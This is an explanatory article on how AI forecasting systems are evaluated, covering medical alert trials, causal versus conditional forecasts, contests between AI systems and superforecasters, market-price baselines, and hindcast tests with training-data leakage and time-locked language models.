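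Lin and colleagues write that they do not fully know how the alerts reduced deaths. Many of these researchers could profit from sales of the system outside Taiwan's military hospitals. A second trial elsewhere would be very useful, but *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*, a review from August 2026, found no other randomised trial in its field whose main result was a reduction in deaths.

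A 2025 trial had less success with a similar idea. *Artificial intelligence-assisted diagnosis and prognostication in low ejection fraction using electrocardiograms* tested ECG alerts for hospital patients whose hearts might be pumping too little blood with each beat. Doctors ordered a heart ultrasound, which shows how well the heart pumps, for 17.1% of patients in the alert group and 17.3% in the control group. Death was a secondary outcome, and 4.3% of patients died with the alerts and 4.5% without (hazard ratio 1.00). This isn't surprising, since the alerts did not lead to more ultrasounds. A trial tests a predictor together with the response to it, so an accurate predictor can fail because people don't act on it.

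Another trial shows how a null result can come to look like a success. According to *Randomized Controlled Trials Evaluating Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Care*, Hill and colleagues used machine learning in English primary care to find people at high risk of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, and offer them tests. Among high-risk people, doctors diagnosed it or a related condition in 5.63% of the intervention group and 4.93% of the control group, a difference that chance could easily explain (P = 0.486). The review also reports that people who took the tests were twice as likely to get a diagnosis (9.41%) as high-risk people in the control group. Random assignment doesn't protect this second comparison, because it sets only the people who turned up for tests against everyone at high risk in the control group.

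The most encouraging later trial tested a warning system that reads nurses' notes as they write them. NEJM Journal Watch reports that researchers randomised 74 hospital units in two health systems, with about 60,000 admissions. In units with the system, 0.55% of patients died in hospital, against 0.95% in the others, or one fewer death for every 250 patients. The number of units matters as much as the number of patients, because a few units that admitted sicker people by chance could shift the result. Some of the nurses may already have been worried about the patients they were writing about, so the trial doesn't clearly show that the system detected risks people had missed. But the system could read every note on dozens of units as it appeared, which no person could do.

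Newer trials don't always measure survival either. *Emerging Artificial Intelligence Tools* describes HEART-AI, a trial of ECG screening for structural heart disease. The trial's main outcomes are the number of cases found and the time until a heart ultrasound. Researchers choose such outcomes partly because they can be measured quickly. A trial of whether Delphi-2M's twenty-year forecasts help people live longer could take twenty years.

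### "If A happens" and "if we do A"

Governments have the same problem as hospitals, but they can seldom run a trial because there is only one national economy. An official considering a policy might instead ask an AI forecaster how likely a bad outcome is if the policy goes ahead and how likely it is if the policy does not.

FutureSearch's *Introducing Decision Forecasts* shows how misleading forecasts about a decision can be. A writer at the company, which sells AI forecasts, asked the language model Claude Opus 5 about a pause on training the most advanced AI systems. The model gave a 62% chance of an AI-caused disaster costing more than $1 billion if American lawmakers passed a pause by the end of 2026, and an 8% chance if they did not. Someone who took these forecasts as advice would conclude that a pause makes a disaster about eight times more likely.

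The model, however, put the chance of a pause at only 1.5%, and its reasoning was that lawmakers would pass one mainly after a great shock, which would itself make a disaster more likely. The 62% describes the kind of world in which a pause happens. Statisticians write this as P(Y | X), the probability of Y given that X happens. The official needs P(Y | do(X)), the probability of Y if someone makes X happen and leaves everything before it unchanged.

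The invented numbers below reproduce the model's forecasts, although in this example a pause always *reduces* the risk.

| | Chance of this situation | Chance of a pause | Disaster with a pause | Disaster without one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Shock** | 2% | 50% | 90% | 95% |
| **No shock** | 98% | 0.5% | 4% | 7% |

A pause happens in about 1.5% of cases, and two-thirds of those follow a shock. The chance of a disaster given a pause is therefore (0.02 × 0.5 × 0.90 + 0.98 × 0.005 × 0.04) / 0.0149, or 62%. Without a pause it is 8%. But if lawmakers imposed a pause whether or not there had been a shock, the chance of a disaster would be 0.02 × 0.90 + 0.98 × 0.04, or 5.7%, compared with 8.8% if they ruled one out. The 62% and 8% forecasts are both accurate, but an official who took them as advice would wrongly decide against a pause.

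FutureSearch tries to get causal answers by limiting the questions it takes. Each question must involve a specific person who supplies the context, will decide soon, and can't easily reverse the decision. The system then prompts the model to imagine advising that person and to forecast the outcome under each option. This suits a charity choosing which grants to make, but not the pause example, which FutureSearch says it did not fix. The company judges that the method works about as well as a great human forecaster giving advice, but it bases this on the model's written reasoning, which is weak evidence without scored outcomes.

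Another approach is to include the other causes in the question. Alexander notes that an AI system could forecast all 1,024 combinations of ten yes-or-no factors, which would be an enormous amount of work for a person. It could then compare cases that differ only in the policy. As with medical records, this fails if an important factor is missing from the list, and Alexander knows of no study of how well it works.

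Even ordinary conditional forecasts are hard to score, because a forecast that begins "if lawmakers pass a pause" can be checked only if they pass one. According to Alexander, the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems on conditional questions around late 2025 and found that they did significantly worse than on unconditional ones, apparently because they partly misunderstood the conditional questions. Experts at the institute expect gradual improvement. They think the systems still trail top superforecasters on conditional questions, despite now matching them on unconditional ones, and would not guess how the systems' conditional forecasts compare with those of an average smart person. A new experiment should give a better measure within months.

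### Replaying history in a game

A computer game can show what would have happened otherwise, because players can reload a saved game, change one thing and play on. *ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and Karger, 2026) tests AI forecasters this way, using Freeciv, a strategy game modelled on *Civilization* in which rival civilisations found cities, develop technology and fight wars. In these tests, the computer plays all sides.

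Each forecaster gets a report on a game at turn 60, with six maps and about 300 lines of tables and events. It then answers questions such as whether the Komi civilisation will have more than 25 cities on turn 240. The answers come from the game's later turns, so nobody has to wait for them.

The researchers looked most closely at nine language models released in 2025. The models made almost no mistakes on questions about the report, but they found forecasting much harder. Their average Brier score was 0.205 for turn 90 and 0.264 for turn 270. The turn 270 score is slightly worse than the 0.25 they would have got by always answering 50%. The 4,655 yes-or-no questions come from only 11 games, so they are far from independent.

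The program tests causal forecasts by copying the saved game, making a change and continuing from there. In one pilot it switched a civilisation's government to a republic, and in another it added 500 gold to a treasury. The researchers asked each model for one forecast with information about the change and one without it, then scored both against what happened in the changed game. In both pilots, all nine models had better average scores with the information, by 0.029 to 0.057 for the republic and by 0.013 to 0.062 for the gold.

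A check with another model, Claude Opus 4.5, complicates this result. Adding a condition with no content hardly changed its Brier score (0.165, against 0.169 without it), but the real condition about the republic raised the score to 0.360. Lee and colleagues take this as evidence that the model was responding to the change it described and not just to the word "if". That seems right, but the model responded badly, since 0.360 is far worse than the score for always answering 50%. The researchers describe these pilots as demonstrations, too small to fully test causal forecasting.

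Two additions would make the test much more informative. Luck affects each game, so comparing one original game with one changed copy mixes the effect of the change with chance. Lee and colleagues propose playing each version many times with different random numbers. They also plan to collect many games in which events such as a switch to a republic happen naturally. Richer civilisations might be more likely to switch, for example, so republics could do well even if switching had no benefit. Comparing forecasts for natural and imposed switches would show whether a model wrongly treats "if A happens" as equivalent to "if we do A".

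Freeciv has fixed rules and computer players that follow simple strategies, and Lee and colleagues warn that skill at forecasting it may not carry over to a world where people adapt. There is some evidence that the skills overlap, since models that did better on the game's ordinary questions also tended to do better on real ones, with a rank correlation of 0.63 for turn 90 and 0.43 over all the turns (1 would mean identical rankings). No such comparison exists yet for causal questions. Alexander's plausible but untested case for the game is that the gap between ordinary, conditional and causal forecasting might be similar in both worlds, even though the real world is harder to forecast.

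Failure in the game is probably more informative than success. A model that can't predict the effect of 500 gold under published rules is unlikely to do better with a tax cut, but one that succeeds may still predict taxpayers' behavior poorly. The game also doesn't test performative prediction, in which a forecast changes the outcome, because its players never see the forecasts. A central bank that publishes a recession forecast, by contrast, has to consider how companies and households will react to it.

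## Do AI forecasters now beat the best human forecasters?

When a question resolves within months and the forecast is unlikely to affect the event, testers can compare AI systems with people directly. In the two main contests of this kind, the best AI systems have roughly caught up with the best human forecasters, but neither contest shows that AI has passed them. Alexander wrote in November 2026 that AI forecasters now equal or beat top human performance on traditional questions, but while there is good evidence that they equal it, the evidence that they beat it is weak.

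### How ForecastBench works

ForecastBench compares AI systems with superforecasters. Karger, Bastani and colleagues (2024), in *ForecastBench*, describe the original design. Every question concerns something that nobody knows at the time of the forecast, so the answer can't leak into a model's training data. A program collects questions every night from nine sources, and the organisers release a new set every two weeks. There are two kinds of question:

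- **Market questions** come from four platforms where people bet on events or forecast them, such as Polymarket and Metaculus.
- **Dataset questions** come from templates and five regularly updated data sources. One example is whether the number of protests in Niger will rise by at least 10% by a given date. Forecasters give probabilities for up to eight dates, from one week to ten years ahead.

Because some questions take years to resolve, the program originally scored unresolved market questions against the platform's price from the day before. If the price was 30%, a forecast of 30% got a perfect score until the real answer was known. This produced results sooner, but it rewarded agreement with the market even when the market was wrong.

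Forecasters also answer different sets of questions, some easier than others, so ForecastBench subtracts an estimate of each question's difficulty from the Brier score. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) works through the benchmark's published code for this adjustment. For market questions on the main leaderboard, the difficulty is the market's own Brier score on the day the forecasts are due. The superforecasters' Brier score on their resolved market questions was 0.0830 and the market's was 0.1003, so their adjusted score is −0.0173. A negative score means the forecaster did better than the market.

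The comparison includes much less human data than AI data. In July 2024, 39 superforecasters answered a set of 200 questions, and their median forecast became the human entry. By August 2026, only 57 of their 90 market questions had resolved. Bastani and colleagues report that the latest AI systems have not answered any of the same questions, so the comparison depends entirely on the difficulty adjustment.

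The adjustment seems to work fairly well. In the Forecasting Research Institute's simulations, rankings based on it correlated at 0.91 with the true rankings, compared with 0.64 for ordinary Brier scores. Dominus found one flaw, which is that the average forecaster does better relative to the market on questions where the market is unsure. But correcting for the superforecasters' mix of questions changed their score by only 0.0006.

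### The July 2026 result

In 2024, superforecasters clearly beat the best language model (p = 0.01). Bastani and colleagues later estimated that superforecasters led by 0.017 Brier points and projected that AI systems would match them in November 2026, with a 95% interval from January 2026 to November 2027.

The Forecasting Research Institute announced in July 2026 that several systems had probably done so. The p-value for Cassi's system was 0.41, meaning that if the system and the superforecasters were equally accurate, the superforecasters would finish at least this far ahead by luck about 41% of the time. The p-values were 0.16 and 0.15 for two xAI entries and 0.14 for one from Google DeepMind.

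A high p-value doesn't prove that two forecasters are equal, because a test with too few questions can miss a real difference. This matters most for xAI and Google DeepMind, whose p-values are low enough that a modest human lead would be unsurprising.

On market questions alone, Cassi's system ranked above the superforecasters. The institute considers this significant because market questions often require judgement about one-off events, while language models may have an advantage on dataset questions, which involve looking up a lot of data. AI systems had already matched the superforecasters on dataset questions in May.

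The institute cautions that its superforecaster data date from 2024, that the statistical extrapolation from them becomes less reliable over time, and that the rankings may change as more questions resolve. Many of the confidence intervals overlap substantially, so the results are more consistent with parity than with an AI lead. The institute planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026, but no results seem to have appeared by early December.

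### Live contests against professionals

Metaculus, a forecasting website, runs a contest series called FutureEval. It pays a team of ten "Pros", people with excellent records on the site, to answer the same questions as AI systems, or "bots", at about the same time, so the comparison doesn't rely on old human forecasts. According to Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results*, the Pros get three days for each question and can see and discuss one another's forecasts. The bots answer in the last hour and a half and can't see the Pros' forecasts.

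The organisers choose the ten best bots using only questions that the Pros don't answer, so a bot that got lucky on those questions gains no advantage in the contest against the Pros. They then combine the ten bots' forecasts into one, usually by taking the median, and do the same for the Pros.

On a yes-or-no question, the bot team's score is 100 times the natural logarithm of b/p, where b and p are the probabilities that the bots and the Pros gave to the actual outcome. If the bots gave it 60% and the Pros 75%, the score is 100 × ln(0.60/0.75), or about −22. A score of zero means the teams did equally well.

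| Season | Bot team's average score | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.9 to 2.4 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −6.6 to 6.0 |

Wilson (2026) reports the summer result in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, with a two-sided p-value of 0.935. The interval in the table is estimated from that p-value.

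The bots showed no improvement over the first four seasons, then nearly closed the gap within a year. Chance probably doesn't explain this, because the intervals for mid-2025 and spring 2026 are far apart. A score of −20 means that the bots typically gave the actual outcome about 82% as much probability as the Pros did. By summer 2026 this had risen to more than 99%. But the change from spring to summer could easily be due to chance (p = 0.784), and with an interval of six points either way, either the bots or the Pros could really be ahead.

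Comparing individuals favours people more. In the spring, nine of the ten Pros scored higher than every bot, but in the summer only four did. The near-tie applies to the best AI systems. A team of all 274 bots in the summer contest scored −12.08, so a bot picked at random would probably do much worse than the best ones.

AI systems have also done well in the Metaculus Cup, which anyone can enter. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that they held five of the top ten places, including first, in the summer 2026 cup, which was still under way. De Neufville, a forecaster who works with the AI company Preseen, had argued a year earlier that language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters, but he has since changed his mind. He still considers the cup closer to an exhibition match than a strict head-to-head contest.

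A high place in an open contest can partly reflect how many questions an entrant answered. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of comparisons between people and AI, gives the example of one of Metaculus's own bots, which came 33rd of 1,130 entrants in the spring cup, in the top 3%. It was also 33rd among the 54 who answered more than three-quarters of the questions, which is below the middle of that group.

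### Objections to the parity claim

Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, has been the most prominent critic of the ForecastBench result. It has a commercial interest in human forecasters staying ahead of AI, but several of its arguments are good.

Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* argues that the benchmark compares improving AI systems with forecasts people made in July 2024. Superforecasters normally work in teams and update their forecasts, but those in the benchmark worked largely alone and hardly updated theirs. In randomised trials, teams did better than individuals. Human forecasters may also have improved since July 2024, because the top ones now use AI to find information.

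Much of this objection doesn't apply to the Metaculus contests, where the Pros make current forecasts and can discuss each question. The best bots have still matched them. Good Judgment's post cites Metaculus as evidence that professionals lead by a large margin, which was true in 2025 but not in 2026. The objection is still a good reason to distrust the exact order at the top of ForecastBench.

A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future* made the opposite complaint, that ForecastBench compares a single language model with the median forecast of a crowd. A crowd's median is usually more accurate than most of its members. This is less of a problem for systems like Cassi's, which combine forecasts from several models.

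Another objection, from a survey respondent quoted in Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, is that with enough attempts, some AI system will eventually beat the fixed human score by chance. For example, if 20 systems were all exactly as accurate as the superforecasters, the luckiest would probably score better. Metaculus avoids this by using separate questions to choose its bot team.

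Good Judgment also says that the questions favour looking up data. Even some market questions do, such as whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record. Metaculus found a pattern that fits this complaint in the spring contest, where the bot team beat the Pros on numerical questions (3.47) but lost on yes-or-no (−2.51) and multiple-choice questions (−5.02), although the samples were small.

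De Neufville now thinks that people often use judgement because a full analysis would take them too long. For one question, Preseen's system read Amharic election results in the Ethiopian election board's files. The bots' accuracy is real even if it comes from reading more documents. But the result may not apply to questions that have no such documents, such as those about a new kind of political crisis.

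The remaining objection is that AI systems may be copying market prices. ForecastBench shows its forecasters a recent market price for each market question, and GPT-4.5's forecasts correlated with those prices at 0.994. Good Judgment also describes a *Financial Times* test on American interest-rate decisions, in which an AI system matched but did not beat the market. According to its written reasoning, the system relied heavily on market-based trackers.

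But a forecast close to the market price doesn't prove that the forecaster copied it. In about half of ForecastBench's market questions, the price is within five percentage points of 0% or 100%, and any competent forecaster will be close to the market on these, even without seeing the price. Whether a forecaster does better than the price is a more useful question.

### Who beats the market price?

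Dominus tried to answer this with 423,396 resolved forecasts on market questions. The analysis covers 527 entries with at least 50 resolved questions each, including the human forecasts and many versions of similar AI systems.

For each entry, Dominus calculated the average adjusted score, which is the entry's Brier score minus the market's. A single lucky question can shift this average, so Dominus recalculated it on 2,000 random samples of the entry's questions, drawn with repeats allowed. If nearly all of these averages fell on the same side of zero, the difference from the market was probably not due to a few questions.

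Running this test on 527 entries can produce false winners, because at the usual 95% level, 2.5% of entries that exactly match the market will seem to beat it by luck. Dominus found 437 entries clearly worse than the market, which left 90 that might have matched it. Luck alone would make about two of those 90 seem to beat the market, and two did: Cassi's system and the superforecasters.

Because there were many tests, Dominus applied the Benjamini-Hochberg correction, which sets a stricter standard so that on average no more than 5% of the reported differences are false. After the correction, 442 entries were significantly worse than the market and none were significantly better.

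Dominus describes these 442 as worse than the price they "were shown", but forecasters see the price from ten days before their forecasts are due, while the adjusted score uses the price on the due date. The newer price is more accurate, with a Brier score of 0.0767 against 0.0843, because it reflects ten more days of news. In a separate count that uses the older price, 204 of 273 leaderboard entries did no better than submitting that price as the forecast, although this count includes no test for luck.

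The claim that most entries do worse than the market is well supported, but there is weaker evidence that none beat it, partly because the test used the price that was harder to beat. The test also had little power to detect a single winner. With 527 entries, a lone winner would need a p-value below about 0.0001, but the smallest value that 2,000 samples can give is 0.0005. At least six entries would have had to reach that minimum before any of them counted as beating the market.

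Without the correction, the p-value for beating the market is 0.004 for Cassi's system and 0.017 for the superforecasters. Dominus argues that these figures deserve attention because other people had singled out both before the analysis. The argument is fair for the superforecasters, who were in the benchmark from the start. It is less convincing for Cassi's system, which the Forecasting Research Institute named because it was at the top of a leaderboard built from much of the same data.

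ForecastBench's organisers tested the same ordinary models with and without the market price, scoring them on a scale where 100 is perfect and always answering 50% gets 50. The models typically scored 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it. Copying the price unchanged would have scored 70.9, so the models' own reasoning made the forecasts slightly worse.

### Why parity and failure to beat the market can both be true

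The July test compared AI systems with superforecasters, and the August analysis compared each with the market. Cassi's adjusted score on market questions is −0.022 (95% interval −0.040 to −0.006), and the superforecasters' is −0.017 (−0.035 to −0.002). The two scores are too close to tell which is better. Both are also so close to zero that, after a correction for 527 tests, neither is clearly better than the market.

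A market price is also a human forecast. It combines the views of many people, some of whom know the subject well and lose money if they are wrong, so a forecaster can be as good as the best individuals and still add little information to the price.

Some evidence suggests that superforecasters add more information beyond the market price than AI systems do. *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (Vaticinus Research, 2026) found that the information general-purpose models added stayed near zero across 25 ForecastBench rounds, while superforecasters added far more. But there was only one round of human forecasts to analyse, and the result may not apply to specialised systems such as Cassi's.

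Good Judgment's *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (2026) reports a Brier score of 0.086 for superforecasters on 16 American elections, against 0.101 for Polymarket. These figures assume a Democratic win in Alaska, which was still undecided, but the superforecasters were ahead either way. The superforecasters were more confident than the market about the Democratic candidates in Iowa, Ohio and Michigan, all of whom won. One national swing towards the Democrats could explain all three wins, so the result is closer to one correct forecast than to 16 independent ones.

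According to Astral Codex Ten, the founder of a forecasting company said his system had turned $35 into $2 million on the prediction market Kalshi in seven months. If that is right, the system found many wrong prices. But founders whose systems lost money are less likely to talk about it, and a few stories can't show how often such systems succeed.

### What to compare a forecaster with once people are no longer the ceiling

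When people were clearly better forecasters than AI systems, comparing a system's score with theirs showed how good it was and how far it could improve. Once a system matches the human score, the comparison is little help in judging how much better the system could get. The Brier score alone doesn't show this either, because some events are unpredictable. The best possible forecast of a fair coin toss scores 0.25, and nobody knows the corresponding limit for elections or wars.

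People and AI systems can also make the same mistake, which a contest between them would not reveal. According to Alexander, top human and AI forecasters said in the summer of 2026 that AI had only a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Problem (one of seven famous problems in mathematics) that year, and AI then solved one. A 5% event does sometimes happen, but Alexander says these forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year.

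Testers therefore need other baselines, and each has its own weakness. Past frequency is the easiest to beat, so a system that beats it may still be far worse than an expert. In the spring Metaculus contest, 33% of yes-or-no questions resolved "yes". Someone who knew this and always answered 33% would have scored 0.221, a little better than the 0.25 for always answering 50%.

A market price is much harder to beat, and beating it shows that a forecaster knows something the traders don't. But testers have to compare forecasts and prices from the same moment, or they may mistake access to newer information for skill. A thinly traded market can also be easy to beat. If AI systems do more of the trading, the price will become partly an AI forecast.

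An AI forecaster can be compared with other models on any question, including those with no market or historical data. Metaculus scores bots against one another this way, and a score of zero means average accuracy. A bot's score therefore depends on which other bots enter, and a mistake they all make doesn't affect the ranking.

### Ranges that are too narrow

Testers can measure a forecaster's calibration by comparing its forecasts with outcomes, without needing a second forecaster. This works for numbers as well as yes-or-no events. For example, a forecaster asked for next month's average petrol price can give a range that should contain the answer nine times out of ten. Testers then count how often the answer falls within the range across many such forecasts.

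QuantSightBench, a 2026 benchmark for numerical forecasts of this kind, showed that language models give ranges that are too narrow, so the true value falls outside them more often than the models' stated confidence implies. Alur and colleagues found the opposite fault in their system's yes-or-no forecasts, which were too close to 50%. A correction that moves a system's yes-or-no forecasts away from 50% could therefore be wrong for its numerical ranges.

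The result is compatible with the bot team's good score on numerical questions in the spring Metaculus contest, because Metaculus averages the ten bots' probability distributions for those questions, which widens the range wherever the bots disagree. If one bot forecasts a petrol price of $3.60 to $3.80 and another forecasts $4.00 to $4.20, their combined forecast covers both ranges. The team's ranges can therefore be reasonably wide even if each bot's range is too narrow. Someone who asks a single model for a budget forecast doesn't get the benefit of this averaging.

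## Can the past be used to test a forecast for decades ahead?

The contests between AI systems and people cover questions that resolve within months. Nobody can score a forecast for 2050 until 2050, but testers can ask a forecaster to predict 2025 using only what people knew in 2000, then compare the prediction with what happened. Such a forecast is called a *hindcast*. Weather services test their models this way on decades of past weather.

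A hindcast is a fair test only if the forecaster doesn't know the outcome. An economist who lived through the financial crisis of 2008 can't forget it when asked to forecast the decade from 2000. Most language models have the same problem, because their training text describes the crisis and what followed.

### How later knowledge gets into the test

Knowledge of what happened leaks into a test on past events most directly through a model's training text. Sarkar and Vafa (2024), in *Lookahead Bias in Pretrained Language Models*, gave a language model transcripts of companies' calls with investors from September to November 2019 and asked what risks each company faced in 2020. The term "COVID-19", which did not exist when the calls took place, appeared in 6.8% of the answers. A model also picked the winners of very close elections to the US House of Representatives from the candidates' biographies,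 with 70–80% accuracy. The winning margins were 0.5% to 2%, so a forecaster who didn't know the results should have done little better than chance.

Sarkar and Vafa tried two obvious remedies, and neither worked. They told the model not to use later information, but it still did. They also removed company names from the transcripts, but a model could work out 70% of them and so connect a passage with what later happened to the company.

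Search results can also leak later information into a test on past events. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, searched the web for "wuhan" and limited the results to pages from before December 2018. The results prominently featured the Wuhan Institute of Virology, which became famous only during the pandemic. Even if the pages were old, a current search engine had ranked them. Some pages also had the wrong date. One result dated January 2024 mentioned a Nobel Prize announced in October of that year.

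The choice of questions can also give away the answers. Paleka and colleagues imagine a time traveller from 2035 who asks whether people will find alien life before 2040. If the traveller already knows the answer, it must be yes, because no one could confirm a "no" until 2040. The same reasoning works on real test questions. In 2021 someone might have asked whether Queen Elizabeth II would live to be 100. A model that knows it is being tested in 2025 can rule out "yes", since she would not have turned 100 until 2026. In one published set of past questions, at least 3.8% had resolved early in a way that made forecasting unnecessary. In another, at least 10% were trivial for similar reasons. Testers can avoid this by using only questions for which they could have confirmed every possible answer by the time of the test.

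Hindsight in the choice of topics is harder to remove, especially over decades. Someone who writes questions today about the years from 2000 to 2025 will probably ask about smartphones and a pandemic, because those turned out to matter. A forecaster in 2000 would have had to think of those topics first. A model could therefore do well on the questions without being able to identify which topics will matter.

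### Why a faint memory is enough

Even a vague memory of an outcome can give a model an unfair advantage. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (Zhang and Stadie, 2026) treats leakage as a shift in a forecast from the value it would have had without leakage towards what happened. Suppose a model without leakage would have given an event a 40% chance, and the event happened. Its Brier score would be 0.36. If a vague memory moves the forecast halfway to 100%, the forecast becomes 70% and the score falls to 0.09. With a perfect memory, the score would be 0, so moving halfway brings three-quarters of the benefit. The benefit is largest for events that a forecaster without leaked information would have found surprising.

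Researchers often look for leakage by checking whether a model scores better on events before its *cutoff*, the date when its training text ends, than on events after it. Zhang and Stadie show that this comparison can mislead, because a model can score better on earlier events even without leakage. They tested five leading models only on questions that resolved at least 30 days after each model's cutoff, so none could have read the answers. When they split each model's questions into an earlier and a later half, four of the five models did significantly better on the earlier half.

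The likely reason is that a model has more information about the world shortly before its cutoff, and this information gradually goes out of date. Zhang and Stadie prove that testers can't separate this effect from leakage using scores alone, however many questions they ask.

Testers therefore need outside information. They can compare the model with another whose training ended before any of the test events, which shows how much scores change over time without a leak. They can also look for a sudden drop in accuracy exactly at the cutoff, since accuracy should decline gradually if there is no leak. Using these methods, Zhang and Stadie found one sign of leakage at a cutoff, but no significant leakage in five other cases where the simple comparison had suggested it.

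### A frozen archive

Testers can keep a model from finding later information through search by saving old documents and letting it search only those. *HINDCAST* (Ye, Dineen and colleagues, July 2026) did this with 18.3 million Reddit posts and comments from January 2024 to January 2026. Each question has its own date, and the database returns only material written before that date. The model can't get around this limit by changing its search.

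The questions came from 216 resolved yes-or-no markets on Polymarket, about half of which resolved "yes". The researchers tested nine models, all older than the period the questions covered. Each model made forecasts with and without the archive.

Searching the archive improved the Brier scores of eight models. Qwen3-32B improved by the largest percentage (23%), from 0.234 to 0.179, while a small version of DeepSeek-R1 got worse, from 0.256 to 0.318. Searches helped most with sports, awards and commodity prices, where people on Reddit had discussed relevant facts. They did the most harm on entertainment questions, nearly all of which asked whether a particular song would top the Billboard chart. Most songs don't, and models without search usually predicted no. With search, they found fans' excitement and treated it as evidence that the song would reach the top.

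The average gain is probably an overestimate. To make sure the archive was useful, the researchers had a language model check how strongly earlier posts supported each market's actual outcome, and they kept only markets with strong evidence. Later knowledge again affected the choice of questions, because someone making a real forecast can't know in advance which topics have good evidence.

The test also covers short periods. The median gap between the forecast date and the market's close was 23 days, and Ye and colleagues say this limits what they can conclude about long-range forecasting.

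A frozen archive limits what a model can look up but not what it learned in training, so an old test can be invalid for newer models. For *Evaluating Strategic Reasoning in Forecasting Agents*, Liptay, Schwarz and colleagues (2026) saved about 10,000 web pages for each of 1,417 questions from October 2025. Models with training cutoffs before that month could be tested fairly, but Claude Opus 4.7, whose cutoff was January 2026, appeared to use knowledge from after October.

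### Giving a model nothing but a date

A more direct test for memory is to ask a model about an outcome without giving it any evidence to reason from. In *Reading or Remembering?* (November 2026), Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar gave language models only the name of a quarter, such as the third quarter of 2009, and asked whether the first official estimate of American economic growth for that quarter was above or below 2% a year. The test covered 100 quarters from 2000 to 2024.

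A model with no memory of the outcomes can still score above an AUC of 0.5, so 0.5 is the wrong baseline. A model trained only on text from before 2012 scored 0.60 on the quarters from 2012 to 2024, probably because its general associations with dates and eras happened to fit the outcomes.

The seven modern models scored between 0.66 and 0.83. A series of models, each trained only on text from before the year in question, scored 0.48 on the same quarters. Six of the seven modern models did clearly better than that, so they had evidently memorized which years had strong growth.

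Arunkumar and colleagues also tested whether this memory improves economic forecasts. They had the models read statements and minutes from the Federal Reserve and added the results to a program that estimates growth in the current quarter. Using models that might have read text from later years, rather than models that had not, changed the program's typical error by between a 0.9% increase and a 3.4% reduction. But with only 50 quarters, the test could reliably detect only reductions of about 9% or more, so it can't show that the memory was harmless. The program also forecast growth no better than the average of past growth did, which made it poorly suited to detecting a small advantage.

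### Models that stop reading at a chosen year

The most thorough remedy is a *time-locked model*, a language model trained only on text written before a chosen date. If its builders keep later text out, the model has no information from after that date to suppress.

| Model | Adjustable settings | Training text | Cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| **ChronoGPT** | about 1.55 billion | Text available by each cutoff | The end of each year from 1999 to 2024 |
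| **Ranke-4B** | 4 billion | 80 billion tokens | Several dates from 1913 to 1946 |
| **Talkie-1930** | 13 billion | 260 billion tokens of English books, newspapers, journals, patents and court cases | The end of 1930 |
| **TypewriterLM** | 7.24 billion | 54 billion tokens of English, nearly all from books in Harvard's library | 1913 |

ChronoGPT is a series of models, so testers can choose the version that matches each forecast. Arunkumar and colleagues used it for their comparisons. Economic historians built Ranke-4B, which also comes in several versions.

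Later text is hard to keep out of a model's training data. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) explain in *Introducing talkie* that old books can contain modern introductions or footnotes, and modern documents can carry the wrong date. They filtered Talkie's training text with a program that looks for anachronistic phrases, but some later text got through. An earlier version with 7 billion parameters could identify Franklin Roosevelt as president in 1936 and name some of his laws. The 13-billion version can give some details of the Second World War and the division of Germany.

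Later ideas can also enter a model when developers train it to hold a conversation. Levine and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to grade Talkie's answers, and they acknowledge that this influenced its behaviour. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) describes a stricter approach, used for TypewriterLM. Every answer in its conversation training uses only words from a particular passage written before the cutoff, plus common words such as "the".

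Luo and colleagues then measured leakage by describing historical events to each model and asking what they were and when they happened. The test used 1,744 of the 2,344 events in their collection, which covers 1700 to 2025. A correct answer about an event after the model's cutoff counts as a leak. When the year didn't have to be right, Talkie gave correct information about 53.3% of events before its cutoff and 0.9% of later ones. For the conversational version of TypewriterLM with the most leakage, the figures were 20.3% and 0.6%. When the year also had to be right, the figures for later events fell to 0.0% for Talkie and 0.1% for TypewriterLM.

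These leakage rates are low partly because of poor recall. TypewriterLM could not describe most of the events its training data should have covered, so the data may also include later events that the model can't describe. Zhang and Stadie's calculation shows that even a faint trace of those events could improve a forecast.

Two of TypewriterLM's leaks were about the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and the US Civil Rights Act of 1964. Luo and colleagues traced them to publications that had begun before 1913 and continued for decades. The library's catalogue gave the year each series started, so the filter let later volumes through.

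A collection of old text can leak information about later events even if every document in it predates the cutoff. Sarkar and Vafa give the example of a collection of financial news that covers only companies that survived, which would make survival look more likely than it was. Historical libraries could have a similar bias if they kept the books that later readers found important.

Training on a clean data set produces a weaker model. Levine and colleagues trained a second model with the same design on modern web pages, and it beat Talkie on standard tests even after they removed questions that would have made no sense in 1930. A bad hindcast from Talkie could therefore mean that the period was unpredictable or that Talkie is a poor forecaster. It is also weak evidence of how well a much stronger modern model can forecast 2050.

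### How surprising is the future to a model from 1930?

Levine and colleagues made a first attempt to measure Talkie's predictions about the future. They calculated a surprise score for each of nearly 5,000 short descriptions of historical events from the *New York Times* feature "On This Day". A language model gives a probability to every piece of text, and the less probable the text, the higher the surprise. They measured surprise in bits per byte, where a byte is roughly one letter and each extra bit halves the probability.

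Surprise rose for events after 1930, especially those of the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off. Luo and colleagues, using their own list of events, found a similar rise around the cutoffs of several historical models. A modern model, Llama 3.1, showed no such rise, which is expected because it had probably read about all of the events.

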